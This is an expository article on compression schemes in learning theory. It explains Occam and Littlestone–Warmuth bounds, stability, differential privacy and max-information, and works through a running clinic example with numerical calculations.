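# Compression schemes as a guarantee of stability and generalisation

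## What it means for an output to depend on its data

In learning theory, a compression scheme describes the result of a computation on a data set by something much smaller, either a few bits or a few of the data points. The computer scientists Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth connected the idea to learning in 1986. A result with a short description cannot depend closely on all of the data, so conclusions drawn from it tend to hold for new data from the same source. Researchers have used this to bound the error of learning algorithms, to keep statistical analyses valid when analysts reuse their data, and to study why large neural networks work on cases outside their training data. "Depend" has two natural meanings here, and the choice between them determines how useful the guarantee is.

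Throughout, the *sample* is n data points drawn independently from one probability distribution that the analyst does not know. Each point is a *sample element*. A *mechanism* is any procedure, possibly randomised, that takes the sample and returns an output. A learning algorithm is a mechanism whose output is a rule for making predictions.

A clinic has the records of 10,000 patients. Each record holds a blood measurement, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a label, which is yes if the patient has a certain illness and no otherwise. To keep the arithmetic exact, suppose that measurements are spread evenly over the range and that a patient is ill exactly when the measurement is 0.3 or more, so 30% of patients are labelled no. The clinic doesn't know the distribution or the threshold. Its mechanism takes the records and returns a rule that predicts yes or no from a measurement.

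The clinic can measure the rule's error rate on its own records, but it wants to know the true error rate, which is the probability of a mistake on a new patient from the same distribution. The difference between the two is the *generalisation gap*. Because the sample is random, it may be unrepresentative, so every guarantee comes with a *confidence parameter* δ, an upper limit on the probability that the guarantee fails. A guarantee that the gap is at most 0.02 with δ = 0.01 means that no more than one sample in a hundred produces a larger gap.

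### A rule fixed before the data arrive

Suppose first that the clinic took its rule from a textbook before it collected any records. Each record is then a fresh test of the rule. Write 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, and the sample error rate is an average of 10,000 independent numbers whose expected value is the true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far such an average can stray. It comes from Wassily Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a paper of 1963. For numbers between 0 and 1, the two-sided form in Weisstein's encyclopedia entry *Hoeffding Inequality* comes to

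$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{sample error}-\text{true error}|\ge t\,\big]\;\le\;2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a gap of at most

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, ln(200) is about 5.30, and t is the square root of 5.30/20,000, or about 0.016. If the textbook rule errs on 12% of the records, the clinic can be 99% confident that the rule's true error rate is between 10.4% and 13.6%. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a million widens the gap only to 0.027, but shrinking the gap tenfold takes a hundred times as many records.

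All of this assumes that the rule was chosen independently of the records. Kutin and Niyogi (2013), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, describe a learning algorithm that violates this assumption by memorising its sample. Its rule returns the recorded label for any measurement in the sample and yes for any other. On the clinic's records this rule makes no mistakes. But a new patient's measurement, taken to enough decimals, matches none of the old ones, so the rule predicts yes and is wrong for 30% of new patients. The gap between the two error rates is 0.30, about eighteen times Hoeffding's figure. It appears with practically every sample, not one in a hundred, and a million records would not reduce it.

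Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each memorised rule taken singly. If one of these rules is fixed and then tested on 10,000 new patients, the probability that it makes no mistakes is 0.7 to the power 10,000, about 10⁻¹⁵⁴⁹. Misleading samples are that rare for any given rule, but the memorising mechanism returns, for each sample, a rule for which that very sample is misleading. Bounds of this type therefore hold only for functions that the analyst chose independently of the sample, a condition that Ligett and Shenfeld (2020) state in *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization*.

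The usual precaution is to split the records, build the rule on one part and test it on the other. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the test is valid because the rule is independent of the held-out part, and that analysts lose this independence when they repeatedly reuse the same held-out data, as they commonly do. Analysis is called adaptive when later questions about a sample depend on earlier answers from it. Learning anything requires some dependence on the data, so we need a way to measure that dependence, starting with a single element.

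### Replacing one element

One way to measure how much an output depends on its data is to replace one sample element and see how much the output changes. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) builds a theory of learning on this idea. Its stability condition limits changes in the loss, a number that scores a prediction, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm has *uniform stability* β if, for every sample and every case, deleting any one element from the sample changes the loss at that case by at most β. Replacing an element is a deletion and an addition, so it changes the loss by at most 2β. For a randomised algorithm, one averages the loss over its coin flips, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) does.

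The expected generalisation gap equals the expected amount by which putting a case into the sample lowers the loss at that case. Suppose z is an extra case drawn from the same distribution as the sample. The expected true error is the expected loss at z of the rule learned without z. The expected sample error is the expected loss at z of the rule learned after z replaces an element of the sample, because all the cases come from one distribution and are interchangeable. The memorising rule has an expected loss of 0.30 at a case outside the sample and 0 at a case inside it, so its expected gap is 0.30. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this expected drop in loss average stability. Uniform stability replaces the average with the worst case, so it bounds the expected gap from above.

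Bousquet and Elisseeff also prove a bound that holds with high probability. For losses between 0 and M, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{sample error}+2\beta+(4n\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and M = 1, a stability of β = 1/n gives an allowance of about 0.076, while β = 0.01 gives about 6.1, which is no use as a bound on an error rate. So β must shrink about as fast as 1/n. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that it does for some important methods, those that minimise the sample error plus a penalty on the complexity of the function. For these, β is inversely proportional to n and to the weight of the penalty.

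This definition works poorly for yes/no rules, however. If two rules differ at a single measurement, the loss there is 0 for one and 1 for the other, so any β below ½ forces the rule to stay the same whenever one element changes. Because n such replacements can turn any sample into any other, the algorithm must return the same rule for all samples. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by studying algorithms that return a score, whose sign is the prediction, and using a loss that changes gradually near zero.

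*Differential privacy* puts a similar condition on the probabilities of outputs. Dwork and others introduced it in 2006 to protect individuals in databases. A mechanism M satisfies it with parameters ε and δ′ if, for any two samples s₁ and s₂ that differ in one element and any set R of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(s_1)\in R]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(s_2)\in R]+\delta'.$$

The δ′ is a small additive allowance, distinct from the confidence parameter. A mechanism that uses no randomness fails the condition for every δ′ below 1 unless its output is always the same, because replacing some record makes a certain output impossible. The standard way to meet the condition is to add noise. The clinic could publish the textbook rule's sample error rate plus random noise of typical size 0.001. Replacing one record changes the error rate by at most 0.0001. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which is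 symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, the condition holds with ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0, so replacing one record makes no set of outputs more than about 1.11 times as likely.

### Learning about one element

One can also ask how much an observer learns about an element of the sample from the output. Ligett and Shenfeld measure this using an observer who knows the distribution but not the sample, and one of the n elements chosen at random. Before seeing the output, the observer's belief about that element is just the distribution. Seeing the output may change this belief, and the distance between the two beliefs is the *stability loss* of the output.

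The parity of a string of coin flips shows that these two questions are different. Let the sample be n fair bits, with n at least 2, and let the output be 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Flipping any bit flips the output, so by the standard of the previous section this mechanism is as sensitive as possible, and it fails differential privacy for every ε and every δ′ below 1. But an observer who sees the output still gives each bit even odds of being 1. With three bits, for example, the samples of odd parity are 100, 010, 001 and 111, and each bit is 1 in two of the four. The same holds for every n, because whatever value one bit has, the number of ones among the others is equally likely to be odd or even, so the stability loss is exactly zero.

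Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, trace the difference to what the observer already knows. Differential privacy protects an element even against someone who knows all the others. Given the parity, that person can work out the last bit with certainty, while someone who knows none of the other bits learns nothing about it. Cuff and Yu show that when the elements are independent, a limit on what the first observer can learn also limits what the second can learn. The converse is false, and parity is a counterexample. The result requires independence. If all n entries of a database are copies of a single coin flip, a differentially private average of them reveals the flip to anyone who didn't know it, though a person who already knew the other entries learns nothing new.

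Parity would make a silly diagnostic rule, but a perfectly trustworthy one in the sense that concerns us. Let the clinic count the yes labels and return "yes for everyone" if the count is odd and "no for everyone" if it is even. One changed label can reverse every prediction. Yet there are only two possible outputs, and both were known before the data arrived. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each with δ = 0.005. The probability that either one has a gap above 0.0173 is then at most 0.01, so the bound holds whichever rule comes out. Compare the 0.0163 for a single rule fixed in advance. (The labels are not fair coins, since 70% are yes, but with 10,000 of them the parity shifts the odds on any one label by a proportion of order 10⁻³⁹⁷⁹.)

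### Bits, or a few of the sample's own elements

The parity rule's output can be written in one bit. If every output of a mechanism can be written in b bits, the mechanism has at most 2ᵇ possible outputs, and b is its *description length*. A clinic that picks a cut-off between yes and no from 1,024 evenly spaced positions is using a mechanism with b = 10.

The other kind of short description uses records from the sample instead of a fixed list. Suppose the clinic puts its cut-off at the smallest measurement with a yes label. The cut-off could be any number, so writing it out exactly might take infinitely many bits, but that one record is enough to rebuild the rule. A *sample compression scheme* consists of a procedure that keeps k of the sample's elements and a second procedure, fixed in advance, that rebuilds the output from those k alone. Some schemes also include a few extra bits, called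 side information. The cut-off rule has k = 1, but the memorising rule has k of about 3,000, because it differs from "yes for everyone" only at the measurements with a no label, and the scheme must keep all of them.

Both rules fit the sample perfectly but behave very differently on new patients. The one-record cut-off errs only on measurements between 0.3 and the smallest yes in the sample, an interval longer than 0.0005 in fewer than one sample in a hundred. An observer who sees the cut-off learns one element exactly, and also that no measurement fell in that interval. Together these facts change the observer's belief about a randomly chosen element by the larger of 1/n and the interval's length. An observer who sees the memorising rule learns about 3,000 of the 10,000 measurements exactly, and the belief about a random element changes by about 0.30, the size of the gap.

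Compression guarantees stability in the observer's sense, meaning that somebody who sees a briefly described output learns little about a randomly chosen element. It does not, in general, guarantee that the output stays the same when an element changes. Ligett and Shenfeld prove the first claim for schemes that keep a few elements. On the second, Dwork and colleagues note that a short description is not enough for differential privacy, which forbids revealing even a few bits about any one person, and that differential privacy does not limit the length of an output. In the clinic example, the cut-off would have moved if the patient with the smallest yes measurement had stayed away. The guarantee does not protect that patient, because it concerns a randomly chosen element, and anyone can read the patient's exact measurement off the published rule.

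## The first compression schemes and their error bounds, 1986 to 2005

A mechanism with description length b has at most 2ᵇ possible outputs, and one can list them all before the data arrive. Each output is then a rule fixed in advance, so the clinic can use its sample to test all of them at once.

### Rules written in b bits

Take one rule on the list and suppose that its true error rate is above t. It labels a random patient correctly with probability below 1 − t, so it labels all n records correctly with probability below (1 − t)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵗⁿ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. So the probability that any rule on the list fits the sample perfectly despite a true error above t is at most 2ᵇe⁻ᵗⁿ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least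 1 − δ, every rule on the list that fits the whole sample has

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The guarantee covers every rule on the list, so it holds for whichever one the mechanism returns, however it used the data to choose. For the clinic's 1,024 evenly spaced cut-offs, b is 10. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, a cut-off that fits every record has a true error of at most 0.0012.

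This is the Occam bound, named after *Occam's razor* (1987) by Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth. *Occam's razor* uses the definition of learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Under this definition, an algorithm learns a class of rules if it runs in reasonable time and reaches any required error rate, with any required confidence. The size of the sample it needs must not depend on the distribution or on which rule in the class is the true one. Blumer and his co-authors showed that a fast method of finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with any set of observations meets this definition.

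Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, as Keinath-Esmail (2023) recounts in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. It applies to classes in which changing a rule's answers at finitely many points always gives another rule in the class. A learned rule errs on few sample points, so adding a list of those exceptions gives a fairly short description that fits the whole sample. The length of Board and Pitt's descriptions depended on δ, and Keinath-Esmail removes this dependence.

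The descriptions can differ in length. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, allots δ × 2^(−L) of the permitted failure probability δ to a rule with an L-bit description. If no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ, and the union bound still works. The length of the returned rule's description then replaces b, so a rule with a five-bit description gets the bound for b = 5 even if other rules need five hundred bits. The analyst must choose the descriptions before seeing the sample.

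### Rules rebuilt from sample elements

A list of 2ᵇ rules is finite, so it cannot include every cut-off between 0 and 1 that the clinic might use. In *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1986) solved this problem by using sample elements to describe a rule. The *compression function* keeps k elements with their labels, and the *reconstruction function* rebuilds a rule from them. Whenever some rule in the class fits the sample perfectly, the rebuilt rule must label all n elements correctly, including the n − k that were dropped. The rebuilt rule does not have to belong to the class, and the kept elements may have any number of digits.

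This is an unusual kind of compression because the kept records make it possible to recover a dropped patient's label from their measurement, but not to recover the measurement itself.

The proof of an error bound starts with k positions in the sample, chosen before the data arrive, such as the 5th and the 20th if k is 2. Applying the reconstruction function to the records at those positions gives a rule that depends only on those k records, so the other n − k records are a fresh test of it. If the rule's true error is above t, it labels all n − k correctly with probability below (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This is true whatever the k records contain, so it is also true on average over them.

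In reality the compression function picks the positions after going through the entire sample, so the dropped records are no longer a fair test of the rule it ends up with. But whichever positions it picks, the rebuilt rule fits the sample. A failure of the scheme, meaning a rebuilt rule with a true error above t, therefore requires at least one set of k positions whose rule is that bad and still labels all the other records correctly. The number of such sets is the binomial coefficient "n choose k", and the union bound gives

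$$\Pr[\text{true error}>t]\;<\;\binom nk(1-t)^{n-k}\;\le\;\binom nk e^{-t(n-k)}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the realisable bound, which covers the case where some rule in the class fits the data perfectly. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\frac{\ln\binom nk+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}.$$

Littlestone and Warmuth also allow side information. With b extra bits, the reconstruction function can build 2ᵇ rules from each set of positions, which adds b ln 2 to the numerator. When k is 0, only the bits remain, and the formula becomes the Occam bound. Their example is a union of several rectangles in the plane, where four points determine each rectangle and the side information records which points belong to the same rectangle.

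For the clinic's rule that puts the cut-off at the smallest measurement with a yes label, k is 1 and the term for selecting the kept record is ln n. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0014. Naming one record out of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, however many digits the measurement has. If the clinic stored its cut-off as a 64-bit number, the Occam bound would be 0.0049. Littlestone and Warmuth make the same comparison and conclude that the precision of the kept point "is a side issue".

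The bound is still about three times too high for this rule, whose error exceeds 0.0005 in fewer than one sample in a hundred. The excess comes from the ln n. For the rule that memorises its sample, which has to keep about 3,000 of the 10,000 records, the bound is about 0.87. The true error is 0.30, so the bound doesn't understate the error but is nearly useless.

### A worked example: rectangles

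Suppose the clinic takes two measurements from each patient, and a patient is ill exactly when both fall within certain ranges. Plotted on a plane, the ill patients lie in a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The clinic predicts yes inside the smallest such rectangle that contains all its yes records. The leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest yes records determine this rectangle, so k is 4. If one patient is extreme in two directions, the clinic keeps any other record to bring the total to four. The extra record doesn't change the rectangle, because a yes record is already inside it and the reconstruction function ignores records labelled no. The table gives the bound for δ = 0.05, and its last column covers the case where no rectangle fits perfectly, discussed below.

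| n | Selection term, ln(n choose 4) | Confidence term, ln(1/δ) | Realisable bound | Allowance when no rule fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.4 | 3.0 | 0.028 | 0.117 |
| 10,000 | 33.7 | 3.0 | 0.0037 | 0.043 |
| 100,000 | 42.9 | 3.0 | 0.00046 | 0.015 |

Nearly all of the bound comes from the selection term, which accounts for the clinic choosing its four records after seeing all of them. The confidence level has a smaller effect. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the bound at n = 10,000 only from 0.0037 to 0.0047.

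A direct argument shows how much the selection term overstates the risk. The learned rectangle lies inside the true one, so it errs only in the border between them. Suppose a strip along each inner side of the true rectangle is just wide enough to have probability t/4. The rule's error can exceed t only if at least one of the four strips contains no record, which has probability at most 4e^(−tn/4). Setting this bound equal to δ = 0.05 at n = 10,000 gives t = 0.0018, half the compression bound, and the formula for t has no ln n term. But this argument works only for rectangles, while the compression proof applies to any rule that k elements can rebuild.

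In 1986 the established error bounds for infinite classes used the *VC dimension*, the size d of the largest set of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. For rectangles d is 4, the same as k. For half-planes, where a straight line separates yes from no, d is 3 but a scheme with k = 2 exists. Littlestone and Warmuth's sample sizes for rectangles were roughly half those given by the existing VC bounds, and their proof was also much shorter. The VC approach had the advantage that a finite VC dimension is necessary as well as sufficient for learning. Littlestone and Warmuth proved only that a compression scheme is sufficient, and they left open whether every learnable class has one.

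Floyd and Warmuth (1995), in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, sharpened the sample sizes. The 1986 formula for the number of records that guarantees an error of at most t contains the term (4k/t) ln(4k/t), which grows faster than k. For rectangles with t = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 it comes to about 11,800 records, although solving the realisable bound numerically shows that about 3,200 are enough. Floyd and Warmuth's formula is linear in k and has the order

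$$\frac1t\Big(k\ln\frac1t+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

They also point out that the factor ln(1/t) cannot be removed in general, because some classes have learning algorithms with schemes of size d that need this many records. Campi and Garatti's *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) traces how it was later removed for schemes whose output does not change when the elements they drop are deleted from the data. Floyd and Warmuth constructed schemes of size exactly d for "maximum" classes, which contain as many rules as their VC dimension allows. The field's main conjecture became that every class has a scheme of size proportional to d.

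### When no rule fits perfectly

Real patients rarely fit a rectangle exactly. In the agnostic case, where no rule in the class need fit the data, the clinic can find the rectangle that makes the fewest mistakes on its records, then shrink it until it only just contains the yes records inside it. Shrinking adds no mistakes, because every yes record that was inside stays inside, so four records still rebuild the rule. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, describe the general version of this step, which they credit to David, Moran and Yehudayoff. It finds the rule in the class with the fewest mistakes, sets aside the elements that rule mislabels, and applies the realisable scheme to the rest.

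The proof changes in one place. For k positions picked in advance, the rebuilt rule's error rate on the other n − k records is an average of independent numbers, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The probability that the true error exceeds this average by more than t is at most e^(−2(n−k)t²). Summing over all selections and solving for t gives

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{error on the dropped elements}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\binom nk+\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n-k)}}.$$

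The numerator is unchanged but is now under a square root. At n = 10,000 the allowance for the rectangle is 0.043, compared with 0.0037 for the realisable bound. With ten times as many records, the realisable bound shrinks about eightfold, while this allowance shrinks less than threefold.

The difference lies in what the sample can rule out. A rule with a true error of 4% has a chance of about e⁻⁴⁰⁸ of labelling 10,000 records perfectly, so a perfect score is overwhelming evidence against it. But a rule with a true error of 13% has about a 7% chance of showing an error of 12.5% or less on 10,000 records. Chance variation hides differences of this size, and it shrinks only as the inverse square root of the sample size.

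Graepel, Herbrich and Shawe-Taylor (2005), in *PAC-Bayesian Compression Bounds on the Prediction Error of Learning Algorithms for Classification*, proved a version that applies when the analyst does not know k in advance. They split δ equally among all possible values of k and numbers of mistakes, which adds 2 ln n under the square root and raises the rectangle's allowance to 0.052. Littlestone and Warmuth had already handled a limited number of mistakes by also keeping the mislabelled elements and using side information to tell them apart from the other kept elements.

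### Exact binomial tails

Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when the error rate is low, because it allows for as much chance variation at 1% as at 50%. The number of mistakes that a fixed rule makes on N independent records follows a binomial distribution, so one can compute the probabilities exactly. Write Bin(N, j, p) for the probability that a rule with true error p makes at most j mistakes on N records. Langford's bound for compression schemes, with k fixed in advance and j mistakes on the dropped elements, is

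$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\max\Big\{p:\ \mathrm{Bin}(n-k,\,j,\,p)\ge \delta\Big/\tbinom nk\Big\}.$$

The exact tail bound is the largest error rate that could plausibly have produced so few mistakes, after adjusting for the number of possible selections. Suppose the clinic's rectangle mislabels 100 of the 9,996 dropped records, about 1%. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's version bounds the true error by 0.053, and the exact tail bounds it by 0.021. With no mistakes, the exact tail gives 0.0037, the same as the realisable bound, so one formula covers samples with and without mistakes.

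In *Margin-Sparsity Trade-Off for the Set Covering Machine*, Laviolette, Marchand and Shah (2005) also used a binomial-tail bound to guide the choice between rules that keep few elements and rules that separate the two labels by a wide margin. Both they and Langford allow k to depend on the data. To account for this, Langford divides δ by a further factor of n. In *PAC-Bayes Risk Bounds for Stochastic Averages and Majority Votes of Sample-Compressed Classifiers*, Laviolette and Marchand (2007) recommend giving small values of k a larger share of δ. A share of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, for example, adds 3.5 to the rectangle's selection term, while equal shares add 9.2 at n = 10,000.

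Langford also shows that no formula using only n, k, δ and the number of mistakes can be much tighter for all schemes. In the example, each patient has one yes/no test result for every possible subset of the sample, and each result equals the true label except for independent random errors. Given a subset, the learning algorithm predicts with that subset's test result. The rules for different subsets then fail independently, so the union bound, which adds up their failure probabilities, is almost exact. For a suitable rate of random errors, Langford's bound fails with probability between δ − δ² and δ.

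Rectangles are far from this extreme. Replacing one of the four kept records with a close neighbour yields almost the same rectangle, so the two rules succeed or fail together. The union bound counts their failures separately, so it came out at twice the direct figure.

### Learning algorithms that compress

Some algorithms used for other purposes turn out to be compression schemes. Graepel and colleagues start with the *perceptron*, a method from around 1960 for finding a plane that separates yes from no. It goes through the sample repeatedly and adjusts the plane by each element that the current plane mislabels. Running it again on only the elements that caused an adjustment, in the same order, gives the same final plane, so those elements are a compressed description of the plane. Because the order matters, the number of possible selections is nᵏ instead of n choose k.

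A classical theorem limits the perceptron to at most (R/γ)² adjustments. R is the distance from the origin to the farthest sample element, and γ is the *margin*, the largest possible distance between a separating plane through the origin and the sample element nearest to it. If R is five times γ, the perceptron makes at most 25 adjustments, and at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the bound on its error is about 0.024. The calculation does not use the number of measurements per patient, so the bound holds even in infinitely many dimensions, where the VC dimension of planes is infinite.

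Floyd and Warmuth had made the general point that any learner that changes its rule only after a mistake, and makes at most k mistakes, provides a scheme of size k. One such learner, the *Halving algorithm*, predicts by majority vote among all rules consistent with the examples it has misclassified. Each new mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so a class of 2ᵇ rules has a scheme that keeps at most b elements. Specifying a rule by b elements instead of b bits gives a worse error bound, because ten bits add 6.9 to the numerator, while ten elements chosen from a sample of 10,000 add 77.

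The *support vector machine* finds the separating plane with the largest margin. Only the elements nearest to the plane, the support vectors, affect its position, and rerunning the algorithm on them alone, in any order, gives the same plane. Graepel and colleagues warn that a formula with few non-zero terms is not enough to make a compression scheme. The relevance vector machine, a related method, returns rules that use only a few sample elements, but rerunning it on those elements need not give the same rule.

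Langford applied the exact-tail bound to support vector machines on eight public data sets and found that it worked poorly. The bound depends mainly on the number of support vectors. When a scheme keeps a fixed fraction of the sample, the selection term grows in proportion to n, so more data do not help. The realisable bound exceeds 1, and is therefore vacuous, once the scheme keeps about 35% of the elements. This happens, for example, with 200 support vectors among 500 examples, even if the machine makes no mistakes.

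The bounds work better for algorithms designed to keep few elements. Marchand and Shawe-Taylor (2002), in *The Set Covering Machine*, built one that combines a small number of simple conditions, such as whether a case lies within a certain distance of a particular sample element. Its compression scheme needs side information as well as the kept elements, for instance to mark which of them are centres. Langford names it as a method for which compression bounds work well. Marchand and Shawe-Taylor also proposed a bound that took account of the proportion of positive cases in the sample. Hussain, Laviolette and colleagues (2007), including Marchand and Shawe-Taylor, showed in *Revised Loss Bounds for the Set Covering Machine and Sample-Compression Loss Bounds for Imbalanced Data* that this bound was incorrect, and supplied a replacement valid for every sample compression scheme.

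## Short answers and reused data, 2015

The bounds described so far limit the error of a rule that an algorithm returns from a single use of a sample. Analysts usually reuse the same records, choosing each new question based on earlier results. This makes the analysis adaptive, so bounds that assume the question was fixed before the data arrived no longer apply.

### Freedman's paradox

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman simulated a study with no real relationships in its data. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, then fitted a regression to predict one column from a weighted sum of the other 50. He kept only the predictor columns that passed a lenient significance test, at the 25% level, and fitted a second regression to them on the same 100 rows.

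Freedman ran the simulation ten times. The blogger Alexej ran it 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox* (2017). The regressions on all 50 columns had an average p-value of 0.50, as expected for pure noise. (A p-value is the probability that chance alone would give a fit at least this good.) The second regressions had an average p-value of 0.011, well below the usual 5% threshold for significance. Twelve or thirteen of the 50 columns pass the first test by luck. That many columns chosen in advance would account for about 12.5% of the variation in the outcome, but the lucky ones accounted for 31%. The textbook test in the second step doesn't account for this selection, so the excess makes the result look significant.

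Confidence intervals also become unreliable. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, ran a similar simulation with 40 rows and 20 useless columns, using software that adds and removes columns according to their significance. The 95% intervals for the selected columns contained the true value, zero, only 42% of the time.

A holdout, or held-out part of the data, is safe to test on only once, because the result influences the analyst's next question. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *The reusable holdout* that the safe options were to write down the whole analysis in advance or to collect a fresh holdout for each step. Writing down the analysis in advance restricts what researchers can explore, and collecting fresh holdouts is expensive.

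If the clinic writes down 1,000 yes/no rules before it sees its 10,000 records, the union bound covers all of them with a gap of 0.025 at δ = 0.01. If it instead chooses each rule based on earlier results, it still tests only 1,000, but it would have tested different ones on other records. The union bound therefore has to cover every rule that could have come up, not just the 1,000 it tested. The number of possible rules depends on how many different results the clinic could have seen.

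### The description-length theorem

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues formalised the problem and addressed it with differential privacy. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues added a much simpler argument based on description length.

Suppose a mechanism A takes the sample S and returns an output from a finite set 𝒴. The output can be anything that the analyst might act on, such as a chosen subgroup, a rounded average or a yes/no answer. For each possible output y, let R(y) be the set of samples that would mislead the analyst in the next step, given that the analyst has seen y. Each of these sets must be improbable when y is fixed in advance:

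$$\Pr[S\in R(y)]\le\beta\quad\text{for every } y\in\mathcal Y.$$

In reality the output depends on the sample. The theorem bounds the probability that the sample is misleading for the output it actually produced. If every output fits in b bits, then

$$\Pr[S\in R(A(S))]\;\le\;|\mathcal Y|\,\beta\;\le\;2^b\beta.$$

If S lies in R(A(S)), then S lies in R(y) for some y in 𝒴, namely y = A(S). A union bound over 𝒴 then proves the result.

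Suppose the clinic looks through its records, picks whichever of 16 patient groups seems to respond best to a drug, and then tests that group on the same records. For a group fixed in advance, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. After the selection, the probability may be as high as 16 × 5%, or 80%. Testing at 0.05/16, about 0.003, brings it back to at most 5%. This is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. But the theorem applies however the clinic chose the group, and the next step could be a learning algorithm with its own error guarantee instead of a test. In that case, R(y) contains the samples on which that guarantee fails. The Occam bound of 1987 covered only the output itself, not later analyses that reuse the data.

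The proof also assumes nothing about the distribution of S beyond the bound β, so the records could be successive readings from one patient, each depending on the last. Independence matters only if the analyst uses something like Hoeffding's inequality to calculate β.

Now suppose the analysis has several steps A₁, A₂, …, and each step can use the sample and all earlier outputs. If step j returns b_j bits, the record of steps 1 to i − 1 is a single output of b₁ + … + b_{i−1} bits, and one can treat those steps as one mechanism. If step i fails with probability at most β_i for every fixed record of earlier outputs, then in the adaptive analysis it fails with probability at most

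$$2^{\,b_1+\dots+b_{i-1}}\,\beta_i.$$

The lengths add up whatever the analyst's reasons for each choice, because the count already includes every sequence of outputs that could have occurred. For a new yes/no rule chosen after seeing b bits, Hoeffding's inequality and the theorem together give a gap of at most

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

More precise answers take more bits. An error rate on 10,000 records has 10,001 possible values, so reporting it exactly takes 13.3 bits. Rounded to two decimals, it takes 6.66 bits, so 100 such answers take 666 bits.

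### Max-information

A short output is not the only kind that reveals little. A differentially private mechanism can return a number with endless digits while revealing almost nothing about the sample. Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information to treat both cases together. The max-information between the sample S and the output Y is the smallest number I such that, for every sample s and output y,

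$$\Pr[S=s\mid Y=y]\;\le\;2^{I}\,\Pr[S=s].$$

So no output can raise the probability of any particular sample by more than a factor of 2ᴵ.

This exact form is too strict for short outputs. Take a sample of 10,000 fair coin flips and a mechanism that returns 1 if the flips match one particular sequence and 0 otherwise. The output is a single bit, but a 1 identifies the whole sample, so the max-information is 10,000 bits. Of course, a 1 will practically never appear. The approximate form ignores such cases by allowing a small slack β′. Let S′ be a fresh sample from the same distribution, independent of Y. The β′-approximate max-information is at most I if, for every set O of sample–output pairs,

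$$\Pr[(S,Y)\in O]\;\le\;2^{I}\,\Pr[(S',Y)\in O]+\beta'.$$

If O is the set of pairs in which the sample misleads the analyst, the inequality implies that the probability of being misled by reused data is at most 2ᴵ times the probability with fresh data, plus β′.

A mechanism whose outputs come from a finite set 𝒴 has β′-approximate max-information of at most log₂(|𝒴|/β′). To prove this, call an output rare if its probability is below β′/|𝒴|. There are at most |𝒴| rare outputs, so their total probability is at most β′. For any other output y and any sample s,

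$$\Pr[Y=y\mid S=s]\;\le\;1\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal Y|}{\beta'}\,\Pr[Y=y].$$

Multiplying both sides by Pr[S = s] gives

$$\Pr[S=s,\,Y=y]\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal Y|}{\beta'}\,\Pr[S=s]\,\Pr[Y=y].$$

Summing this over the pairs in O whose output is not rare, and adding β′ for the rest, shows that the definition holds with 2ᴵ = |𝒴|/β′. For a 10-bit output and β′ = 0.01, the max-information is at most about 16.6 bits.

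Going back from max-information to the description-length theorem costs something. If each R(y) has probability at most β, the definition gives a failure probability of at most |𝒴|β/β′ + β′. The best choice of slack is β′ = √(|𝒴|β), and the total is then

$$2\sqrt{|\mathcal Y|\,\beta},$$

compared with |𝒴|β from the direct proof. When β shrinks exponentially with the sample size, as in Hoeffding's inequality, the square root matters little, because about twice as many records make up for it. With 10,000 records, a 10-bit output and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed gap rises from 0.025 to 0.030.

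The loss is much more serious for significance tests, where β is not tiny. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) proved in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* that testing at the level (α − β′)/2ᴵ keeps the false-positive rate within α after a selection with β′-approximate max-information I. For the clinic's 16 groups and α = 0.05, the best choice of β′ gives a level of about 0.00004, 80 times stricter than the 0.003 from counting directly.

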